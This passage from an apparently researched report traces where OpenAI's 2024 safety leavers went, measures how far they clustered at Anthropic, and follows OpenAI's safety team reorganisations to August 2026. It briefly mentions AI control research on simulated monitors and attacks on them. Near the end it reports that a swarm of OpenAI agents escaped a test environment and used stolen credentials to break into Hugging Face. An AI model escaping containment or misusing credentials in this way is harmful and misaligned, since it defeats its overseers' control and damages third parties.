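Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the agency more attention and money. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart had, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the agency more.

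### Why so few went into government

Politics is the best-documented obstacle, but it is documented in only one person's case. It cannot explain why nobody went into government in 2024, when Biden was president and his administration had just hired Christiano. Politics probably mattered much more after April 2026, because any Anthropic researcher considering applying to CAISI would have known what happened to Burns, and researchers elsewhere could see that his successor had lasted only three months.

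Money must have played some part, though there is no direct evidence that it kept any of the 2024 leavers out of government. Most US civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year, while the largest pay packages at AI companies in 2024 were as big as CAISI's annual budget. That budget also limits the number of jobs. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, a $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

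A related problem is that US conflict-of-interest law generally bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. A CAISI director with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the most important companies the agency tests, would have to sell the shares or stay out of decisions about that company. Selling shares in a private company can be difficult. Whether the rule deterred any particular leaver is a guess. The reported objection to Burns was his former employer, not his investments.

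People who never worked for an AI company can also come under suspicion. A week before Burns's removal became public, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported on White House staff whom Jason Matheny, a senior Biden adviser, had brought in under a little-known law. Matheny and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some critics called a conflict of interest. A government that excluded everyone with such connections would have trouble finding experts, because so many people in the field have worked for the big developers or taken money from their backers.

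Irving has described another reason, related to the work itself. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave the UK institute, he recalls that when he quit DeepMind he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He had assumed that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, where researchers have deeper access to the best models, a view he now calls "a bad take". Some experiments need that access, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, but he came to think that company researchers mistake this part of the field for the whole. If many of those who left OpenAI in 2024 shared his earlier view, it would help explain why so many chose Anthropic.

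His two years in London are the best evidence that a government can offer this kind of researcher a worthwhile job. In his first days he helped get the technical wording right in the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. He also helped start a team working on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The institute also studied AI control, ways to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its users. No developer had such defences in place when that research began, so one group of researchers built simulated ones and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind.

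Irving was recruiting his replacement when he wrote this, so he had a reason to be positive. He was leaving for family reasons and planned to start an alignment research nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Still, the British institute had kept a senior researcher for two years, while its American counterpart went through two directors in four months. The shortage of safety researchers in government may be largely an American problem.

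Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, moved in the opposite direction. In June 2026 he said he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. He told Axios that a frontier AI company was "a new kind of institution" and that he wanted to help shape it (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). His team would work on the company's policy positions and internal governance, which overlaps with what Miles Brundage's group had done before it closed.

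### Saunders and Kokotajlo's evidence to lawmakers

William Saunders and Kokotajlo tried to influence the law without holding office. They began with SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, broadly those that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

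OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle such risks. Former OpenAI researchers William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo replied within days in a letter to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener. They questioned the company's good faith, noting that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation but now opposed this bill.

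Kokotajlo told Goldman that when he joined OpenAI in 2022, the plan had been for companies to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Those commitments would then serve as a "template for legislation and regulation". He called OpenAI's opposition to the bill "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. The company could fairly answer that supporting regulation does not mean supporting every bill, and that fifty different state laws would be hard to follow. But Congress showed little sign of passing a national law, so in practice waiting for one meant having no binding rules for some time.

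People with no stake in OpenAI's position also opposed the bill. Critics thought its supporters were preoccupied with speculative dangers and would punish developers for building general-purpose models when the harm came from particular uses. The letter could not settle that argument, because the researchers who wrote it knew a lot about OpenAI's conduct but had no special knowledge of how the bill would affect a university or a small company.

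On 17 September 2024, Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law alongside former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and two other witnesses. He said that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, that nobody knew how to ensure it would be safe, and that OpenAI had repeatedly prioritized fast releases over rigorous testing.

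Much of Saunders's testimony was opinion or information already in OpenAI's own publications. For instance, he warned that the company's new o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which OpenAI had disclosed when it released the model five days earlier. His most useful evidence, which only an insider could have given the Senate, was about security. He said that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, he or hundreds of other engineers could have exploited weaknesses in its systems to get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint about the company's security, though Aschenbrenner was mostly worried about foreign governments, not employees.

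Saunders could not say whether OpenAI had fixed these problems after he left in February. A witness's inside knowledge goes out of date quickly in this industry, and Congress had no agency that could routinely inspect the companies for newer information. Saunders called for independent testing of AI systems and for legal changes that would make it easier for employees to raise concerns.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 twelve days after the hearing. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, even if nobody used them in risky settings. A year later he signed a milder California law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects staff who manage catastrophic risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and would probably have covered Saunders in his old job. It is hard to know how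 much the former employees contributed to the law.

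## Whether the moves concentrated safety researchers in a few institutions

More of the people who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 went to Anthropic than to any other employer. Whether AI safety research became more concentrated depends on where everyone in the field works, so this pattern alone doesn't show that it did. If only a small share of the field changed jobs, their moves would have had little effect on its overall concentration. Because these researchers all came from OpenAI, their moves could even have left safety researchers less concentrated than before.

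### Where two groups of leavers went

A count that starts from well-known moves to Anthropic will overstate the share of researchers who went there. A fair count needs a list of people compiled for another reason. Two such lists exist. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", by Burns and colleagues, lists twelve authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI in December 2023. In August 2024, Goldman named ten people as having left the company.

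Seven of the paper's authors left OpenAI in 2024. Five of them are also among Goldman's ten, so the two lists are not independent tests, and together they cover twelve people.

| Researcher | List | First known destination | Latest known employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Both | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Both | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Both | Anthropic | Unknown since April 2026 |
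| Ilya Sutskever | Both | Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | SSI |
| Jeffrey Wu | Both | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pavel Izmailov | Paper | Anthropic | New York University and Anthropic |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Paper | His own investment fund | The same fund |
| John Schulman | Goldman | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Todor Markov | Goldman | Anthropic | Unknown since April 2025 |
| Jonathan Uesato | Goldman | Probably Anthropic | Unknown |
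| Steven Bills, Yuri Burda | Goldman | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar | Paper | Not known to have left in 2024 | Not established |

The simplest measure of clustering is the share of people who went to the most popular destination. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, accounts for all destinations by squaring each one's share and adding the results. The index is 1 if everyone goes to one employer and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if ten people go to ten different employers. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular employers that would produce the same index.

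Six of the seven authors who left have a known destination. Four went to Anthropic, one to SSI and one to his own fund:

(4/6)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 18/36 = 0.50

Anthropic's share is 67%, and the index is the same as if the six had divided equally between two employers. Among Goldman's ten, six have a firmly established destination, and all but Sutskever went to Anthropic:

(5/6)² + (1/6)² = 26/36 = 0.72

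Here Anthropic's share is 83%. Adding Uesato would raise it to 86% and the index to 0.76.

In groups this small, a few unknown destinations can change the results a lot. If Uesato, Wu, Bills and Burda all went to Anthropic, its share of Goldman's ten would be 90% and the index 0.82. If they went to four different employers that hired nobody else on the list, the share would be 50% and the index 0.30. Among the seven authors, only Wu's destination is unknown, so the ranges are much narrower, at 57% to 71% for Anthropic's share and 0.39 to 0.55 for the index.

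For Goldman's ten, the true figure is probably not near the top of the range. Anthropic's alignment researchers publish often, so someone who had worked there for two years would probably have been listed as an author by now. Someone who had left research or joined a secretive company would be much harder to find. But even the lowest figure means that half of the group chose the same employer, which is substantial clustering.

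### How the result depends on whom one counts

The answer depends more on which people are counted, and at what date, than on the unknowns. The table below includes only people with a known employer and leaves out Uesato.

| People counted | Known employers | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's authors who left, first destination | Anthropic 4, two others with 1 each | 67% | 18/36 = 0.50 |
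| Goldman's ten, first destination | Anthropic 5, SSI 1 | 83% | 26/36 = 0.72 |
| All 23 publicly named leavers, first destination | Anthropic 6, nine others with 1 each | 40% | 45/225 = 0.20 |
| All of the paper's authors, end of 2024 | OpenAI 5, Anthropic 4, two others with 1 each | 45% | 43/121 = 0.36 |
| Paper's authors who left, latest employer | Anthropic 3, two others with 1 each | 60% | 11/25 = 0.44 |
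| Goldman's ten, latest employer | Anthropic 2, two others with 1 each | 50% | 6/16 = 0.38 |

Including policy staff changes the measured concentration the most. Of Kokotajlo, O'Keefe, Brundage, Campbell, Adler and Ngo, four joined different organisations and two went independent. None joined Anthropic. Their concentration index is 6 × (1/6)² = 0.17, the lowest possible for six people. Adding these six and Lilian Weng to the count lowers Anthropic's share to 40%.

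Both lists lean towards technical researchers. The weak-to-strong paper came from the Superalignment team's generalization group, so all its authors did or supervised machine learning experiments. Goldman's list is also all technical and leaves out O'Keefe, Gretchen Krueger and Kokotajlo himself, who had left before her article appeared. Few employers have the models and chips that technical researchers need, so these lists overstate how much the whole group clustered at a few employers.

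Some of the technical researchers are also borderline cases. According to OpenAI, Izmailov had changed teams before he lost his job. Its introduction to a talk in early 2024 described him as working on reasoning and previously on Superalignment. If he is excluded, three of the five remaining authors with a known destination went to Anthropic, and the index is 0.44.

The leavers clustered at Anthropic, but the twelve authors as a group, including those who stayed, became less concentrated. In December 2023 all twelve worked at OpenAI, so their concentration index was 1, the maximum. If the five who are not known to have left were still there a year later, the index had fallen to 0.36.

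Later moves spread the researchers further. Schulman and Burns both left Anthropic, and Izmailov now has a second employer. The table counts him at Anthropic, but his personal website lists his New York University post first. Counting him at the university would lower the authors' latest index from 0.44 to 0.28. The figure for Goldman's ten is less certain because it is based on only four people. If Markov and Uesato both still work at Anthropic, four of the six with a known employer would be there and the index would be 0.50, still well below the figure for first destinations.

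### Safety staff at the largest developers

The newest headcount of safety staff comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her figures as roughly 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

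The twelve leavers on the two lists make up about 3% of those 373 people, and the six who certainly went to Anthropic make up less than 2%. Those six would have been a larger but still small share of Anthropic's own safety staff, about 7% if half of the remaining 170 people worked there.

It is also possible to work out whether moves like these make a field more or less concentrated. Suppose k people leave an employer with a staff of a for one with a staff of b. The sum of squares changes by

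(a − k)² + (b + k)² − a² − b² = 2k(b − a + k)

This is positive, meaning concentration rises, only if the new employer ends up with more staff than the old one had to begin with (b + k > a).

On Olson's figures, the six researchers' moves made safety staff slightly less concentrated, though the difference is too small to matter. OpenAI would have had about 206 safety staff if the six had stayed, and Anthropic cannot have had more than 170 even with them. If the 170 are split evenly between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the concentration index for the four companies is 0.39, compared with 0.40 if the six had stayed at OpenAI.

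The result depends on who counts as safety staff, and Mentat points out that the column's figures are not based on a clear definition. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI had about 16 AGI safety staff left in August 2024. Olson's figure, nineteen months later, was twelve times as high. OpenAI had grown, but the main reason for the difference is probably that Olson counted people who work on the safety of current products and Kokotajlo did not.

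On Kokotajlo's narrower definition, OpenAI started with about 30 people. Concentration rose if Anthropic had more than 30 comparable staff after the six arrived. Nobody has published a count, but Anthropic probably did, because alignment research was a large part of its identity and it was recruiting heavily. The moves may therefore have made AGI safety research a little more concentrated and safety work in general a little less so.

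None of these counts covers the whole field. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, has objected that headcounts tend to include only people at AI safety organisations and miss academics. Olson's count leaves out universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Including researchers at those institutions would make those who left OpenAI an even smaller share of the total.

*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* estimates how much of the research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind concerns safety. OpenAI's share was much higher than its reputation would suggest, though the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. The comparison is also rough because the DeepMind data came from an index of papers, while the OpenAI and Anthropic data came from posts on their websites. OpenAI seemed to post more selectively than Anthropic.

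Headcounts could understate how much the moves concentrated the field, because a well-known research leader can attract people who never worked at OpenAI. Leike recruited for his new team in the post announcing his move. If he drew in 20 others, he did more to concentrate the field than the rest of the leavers combined. But many of those recruits might have chosen Anthropic anyway, because it already had a strong reputation for safety. That reputation came partly from its founders. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic* notes that Dario Amodei had been head of safety at OpenAI and that Daniela Amodei had led safety and policy there.

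### The estimate that 55% of the talent is at Anthropic

A much higher figure for Anthropic comes from a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One participant said that more than half of the "talent-weighted safety people" in effective altruism worked at Anthropic. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. When another participant asked what the claim was based on, the first put the share at about 55%, citing spreadsheets made over several years and conversations with others who had looked at the number.

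Olson found more than half of the safety staff at OpenAI, but counted a different group. The LessWrong figure includes only people connected with effective altruism, a movement with much closer ties to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Only Olson's count would include an engineer who builds filters for ChatGPT and has no interest in the movement.

The figure also weights people by talent. Suppose 38 of 100 safety researchers work at Anthropic, and the estimator thinks each of them is worth two researchers elsewhere. Anthropic's weighted share is then 76 / (76 + 62), or 55%, compared with 38% by headcount. The weights are one person's opinion of other people's ability, and an observer may rate Anthropic's researchers highly partly because they work at Anthropic.

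Another participant was sceptical of the estimate of Anthropic's share, "especially if you're including non-technical talent". This doubt is sensible because the policy staff who left OpenAI all went elsewhere. The first participant replied that listing organisations with full-time safety employees put Anthropic's share well above 50%, but that this method probably overcounted. Nobody else can check either figure without the spreadsheets.

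The estimate is reasonable evidence that a well-informed person saw Anthropic as by far the largest employer in one part of the field, but it provides little information about how that happened. In a hypothetical group of 400 equally weighted people, with 220 at Anthropic, the six who certainly moved there from OpenAI would account for 1.5 percentage points of Anthropic's 55% share. Most of the concentration must have come from Anthropic's founding and its ordinary hiring.

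### SignalFire's figures

News reports also often cite 2025 figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, as evidence of a flow towards Anthropic. SignalFire reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one.

These ratios do not measure safety staff. Most engineers at all three companies build or run models and products, and safety researchers are a small part of any such total. The ratios also do not show how many people moved, since eight moves in one direction and one in the other produce the same ratio as 800 and 100.

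They do not show motives either. Fortune (2025) suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety had attracted some top engineers, but also mentioned flexible working, clear career paths and Claude's popularity among software developers. Its examples were Leike and two former Google researchers, Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby. Parmar helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and is not known for safety research.

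Safety staff have also moved to OpenAI. In February 2026 it hired someone from Anthropic for a safety post with a listed salary of $555,000, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire*. One hire does not change the overall pattern, but a company that has lost safety staff can recruit others by offering high pay.

### Google DeepMind or Anthropic

Even if the 2024 moves had little effect on concentration, researchers disagree about whether Anthropic already has too many safety people. The alignment researcher Mark Xu argued that it does in a short post in late 2024, *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*. He thought Google DeepMind could well end up building the most capable models, because it has plenty of talent and Google owns its computers. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies such as Amazon, which could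 one day start a competing project and stop renting it out.

Xu also thought that researchers had a systematic reason to choose badly. In his view, Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for them to work, which can attract them even when they would do more good elsewhere. He had heard, but had no first-hand evidence, that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind. The 2024 departures fit his description. None of the 23 people who left OpenAI's safety and policy teams is known to have gone to Google DeepMind, although it also had large models and a safety team, and had recently started a safety group in the San Francisco Bay Area.

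One commenter replied to Xu's post that concentration might be good because strong researchers learn from one another and improve one another's work, so the tenth person on a team could add more than the first. The commenter also guessed that Anthropic gave each safety researcher considerably more computing power. Xu himself had accepted that office politics and bureaucracy might make researchers at Google DeepMind less productive.

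Another reply used a distinction from the study of accidents. In an O-ring process, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, every part has to work. A Swiss cheese process has several layers of protection, each with holes, and an accident happens only if something gets through all of them. The two lead to different conclusions about where an extra researcher should go.

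If safety depends on ten steps that all have to go right, an extra researcher does more good at a company that is already careful. If the researcher raises the chance of success at one step from 80% to 90%, the overall chance of success rises by about 9 percentage points when the other nine steps each succeed 99% of the time, but by only 1.3 points when they each succeed 80% of the time.

In the Swiss cheese model, the advantage is reversed. An extra layer that stops half of all failures reduces a 10% risk to 5% and a 40% risk to 20%. The riskier company benefits more, which supports Xu's position as long as its staff can add the layer. Real AI companies probably have some of both. Monitoring can catch a failure that testing missed, but neither helps if executives ignore the results.

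Much of the discussion was about how much influence safety researchers could have at each company. Google DeepMind is larger and more bureaucratic than Anthropic, so a few researchers may find it harder to change its decisions. One commenter who had spent tens of hours studying both companies thought that even Anthropic's safety culture was not yet good enough but might improve, while Google DeepMind was "too intractably far gone". Others disagreed, pointing out that Google DeepMind had published more on international cooperation and that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had supported an international AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another noted that published alignment research can be useful to everyone, wherever the researchers work.

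To make his case, Xu would need to show that adding safety researchers changes what Google DeepMind does. Good evidence would be a delayed release, or a safety method the company adopted because of pressure from its own staff. His opponents would need to show that researchers achieve more when they work together in one place. Leike's career is hard to use as evidence for this because at Anthropic he had more colleagues with the same interests but probably also more computing power, which could explain any improvement in his research.

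Xu thought the choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably mattered less than the choice between an AI company and an outside organisation. He warned that if AI caused a serious but survivable disaster, the public might see anyone who had worked for an AI company as corrupted, much as some environmentalists see former oil company employees. A commenter doubted this, pointing to Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and METR founder Beth Barnes, who had all gone from large AI companies to respected nonprofit or government jobs. Xu answered that he was worried about how people would see safety researchers in the future. Burns's removal from CAISI in 2026 gives Xu's warning some support, although the apparent cause was a political dispute, not a disaster.

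### Joining anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took the concern about concentration seriously but still joined Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, he would help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

He called the objection "a real concern" for several reasons. Researchers in one company may come to think alike and become less willing to criticise it. Some would probably be more useful elsewhere. If the company fails or behaves badly, a large part of the field fails with it. He also listed concentration among the reasons to think Anthropic might do more harm than good. When its defenders ask people to imagine the AI industry without Anthropic, as they often do, a fair comparison has to include what its staff would do instead.

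Carlsmith's answer was mostly about his own case. He thought he could do this particular job better at Anthropic than anywhere else, and he expected to benefit from colleagues with similar interests. Beyond that, he wrote, he was "mostly just biting the bullet". This is a good argument for one person taking one job, but it would not justify a general preference for Anthropic, and Carlsmith did not claim that it did. Even if hundreds of people each reason soundly about their own careers, the field can end up more concentrated than any of them would like.

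Carlsmith tried to limit some of the drawbacks. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. His post was fairly good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism, since he wrote in it that the company had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction and that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

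A reader asked why he was comfortable owning Anthropic shares while working on a document that might lead him to conclude that further development was unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that their own shares had little effect on their decisions and that people's social and professional surroundings distorted their views far more. Another reader answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. If the employee is right, concentration is a bigger problem than it would seem from the shares alone, because giving away shares is easier than escaping the shared assumptions of one company's staff when you work and socialise mainly with them.

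Carlsmith's position holds more widely only if the people who follow him remain willing to oppose Anthropic when it matters. Public statements like his help, but a company can tolerate an essay without giving up much. A much better test would be a case in which Anthropic gave up something profitable because its safety staff objected.

### The case for leaving Anthropic

Some critics think safety researchers should not be at Anthropic at all. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, claims that dozens of people there work on making its models more capable because they believe having Anthropic at the frontier is good for the world, though they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks that belief is wrong. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation for safety increases the number of talented people building dangerous systems.

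Samin's complaint is about capabilities staff, and he accepts that some people at Anthropic do very useful safety work. Jacob Coxon, whose September 2026 resignation Fortune covered in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), was also a capabilities researcher. Criticizing a safety researcher like Leike for joining Anthropic requires a further argument, perhaps that safety researchers make the company look more responsible than it is, or that they would achieve more by campaigning for limits on AI development. In the LessWrong discussion, the participant who made the 55% estimate also made the second argument, saying that the people who had gone to Anthropic could instead have drafted treaties, briefed politicians and explained the danger to the public.

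Carlsmith considered a version of this argument before he joined. He supports restraining AI development, but he thinks someone also has to learn how to make advanced systems safe, because otherwise the time gained by a pause would go unused. He also thinks a company can promote restraint from within, for example by publishing credible evidence that its own models are dangerous.

An April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, proposes that these researchers start a new and safer AI company, controlled by a nonprofit board with the power to fire the chief executive. The joke is that this describes OpenAI, the company Anthropic's founders had left. Leaving to start another frontier developer would make safety researchers less concentrated, but it would also add a competitor to the race, as SSI does.

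People who favour leaving would therefore need to show that the departures would change Anthropic's behaviour or public policy enough to outweigh the lost research. OpenAI's experience is not encouraging. The 2024 departures may have helped California's later AI law, but OpenAI went on developing more powerful models. A larger or better coordinated walkout might achieve more.

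## How OpenAI's safety teams were reorganised and staffed afterwards

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff at least six times between May 2024 and August 2026, and it kept hiring. By early 2026 about 200 people there worked full-time on safety, by Olson's count, but none of the people who had led the main safety teams at the start of 2024 still led them.

### The first reassignments

When OpenAI closed Superalignment, it moved the remaining 25 or so members to other research teams. It did not publish a list of where they went, but one of the team's papers gives some idea of how many stayed. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" had twelve authors, eight of whom seem to have still been at the company when the team closed. Five of those eight apparently stayed past the summer. Schulman ran alignment research until he left in August, and it is unclear who took over from him.

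Later in May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on its most important safety decisions. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, the committee's members were Altman, some of the other directors and five senior employees: Schulman, Lilian Weng, Aleksander Madry, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

This was an odd arrangement for an oversight body, since most of the employees on it ran the work it would review and the chief executive was also a member. OpenAI changed it in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and Altman left the committee. By April 2025, only two of the five employees, Knight and Pachocki, still had the same or similar jobs.

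Madry was the first of the five to move. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him from Preparedness, the team that tested models for catastrophic risks, to a job in AI reasoning. Safety was still part of his new role, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI made no public announcement, and a few days later US senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety at the company. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety job with any real power. That is one anonymous opinion, but it suggests that some staff saw the move as more than a routine transfer. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced Madry, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day.

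In October, OpenAI closed Miles Brundage's policy team, AGI Readiness. Its economists joined Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the rest of the staff moved to various other teams, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). Brundage's job had already narrowed over the years. He once worked on safety testing methods and on national and international rules for AI, but by the end he worked only on preparing for a possible superhuman AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired Anna Makanju, a former national security official, and Chris Lehane, a political operative, for senior policy jobs.

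OpenAI continued some of the readiness team's work, most obviously on economics, but Steven Adler and Rosie Campbell both left within about five weeks of the team's closure.

### What Mission Alignment was for

A month before AGI Readiness closed, OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team. Many accounts of the company's safety troubles describe it as Superalignment's replacement. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it "Superalignment's successor", while Gizmodo says only that it seems to have been one.

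The Superalignment team did technical research on how to control AI systems more capable than people, while the Mission Alignment team existed to promote the company's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The "alignment" in the latter's name seems to have meant keeping the company true to its mission, rather than making a model do what people intend.

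The dates and sizes also suggest that Mission Alignment was not a replacement for Superalignment. Altman announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving. Superalignment had closed four months earlier, and its members already had other jobs. Mission Alignment had seven employees when it closed, compared with about 25 left in Superalignment at the end. Superalignment's successors were the research teams that took in its staff and the alignment group that Schulman briefly led.

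OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026, about 16 months after creating it, and transferred all seven employees to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". The team's specific job was to keep the company focused on its mission, so disbanding it was a smaller loss than the earlier closure of Superalignment, which did core alignment research.

### Preparedness loses its head and finds another

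Candela led Preparedness for about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI, because he missed hands-on technical work. OpenAI did not appoint a new head. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that all safety governance had moved under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. Its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at OpenAI for five years and was in charge of deciding which safeguards a model needed.

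The chair was to change every year, which OpenAI said would balance experience with fresh perspectives. OpenAI did not publish the other members' names. One former employee said that even inside the company "details about safety procedures were very siloed", so it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Financial Times had just reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI disputed that its testing had become less rigorous. Sources told Fortune that testing had been short before, with staff given only nine days for GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, when it still had a separate Preparedness team with its own head.

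In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, a $555,000 post, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill it. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that advanced AI brought "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was little time to deal with them.

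His appointment is the clearest example of OpenAI recruiting a safety leader from a rival. The job had been vacant for more than ten months before he was appointed. In April OpenAI added a Safety Fellowship, which funded independent work on safety and alignment by outside researchers. Fellows can bring in new ideas but would not normally have authority over a launch.

### Safety moves under research

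In the spring of 2026, Altman handed direct responsibility for safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and for security to Greg Brockman. This account comes from a blog post relaying The Information's reporting, Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, so the details are less certain than those of the changes that followed in July.

Chen explained the July reorganisation to staff in a memo obtained by Maxwell Zeff of Wired. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and taken over the team from Weng in 2024. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced him as interim head.

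Chen argued that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them after shorter gaps. He told Wired that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

There are good reasons for this. A team that sees a model only when it is nearly finished has a few days to find problems and little chance of getting anyone to retrain it, while a safety researcher who is there from the start can influence the training. But Chen took the faster schedule as given and changed the safety organisation to fit it. Critics cited by The Next Web objected that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Glaese now has to help advance research and also say when it should stop. To block a launch, Jain's team has to persuade an executive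 who is responsible for both.

Achiam had resigned after nine years at OpenAI, a few days before Heidecke's exit became public. Agarwal left the same month. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left by August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. It is unclear where Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal went next.

That July OpenAI also revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Part of Preparedness's job was to catch this sort of behaviour early. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack.

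OpenAI denied the Financial Times story, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which added the statement to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

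The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that senior staff in different teams each look after one kind of risk and that Scandinaro now works on the consequences of AI systems that improve themselves. They disagree about whether people organised in this way are still a team. In practice, whether anyone looks at all of a model's risks together matters more. Jain is the obvious person to do so, but she is also responsible for everything else in Safety Systems. The spokesperson called her "our head of safety" and left out the word "interim", which may mean that OpenAI has made her appointment permanent but does not establish it.

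| Date | Safety of current models | Alignment research | Testing for catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Lilian Weng | Jan Leike | Aleksander Madry |
| July 2024 | Weng | John Schulman | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| December 2024 | Johannes Heidecke | Unclear | Candela |
| May 2025 | Heidecke | Unclear | Several teams, with Sandhini Agarwal's committee deciding on safeguards |
| March 2026 | Heidecke | Probably Mia Glaese | Dylan Scandinaro |
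| August 2026 | Saachi Jain, under Glaese | Glaese | Separate leads for each risk, under Jain |

### Three dismissals and a resignation

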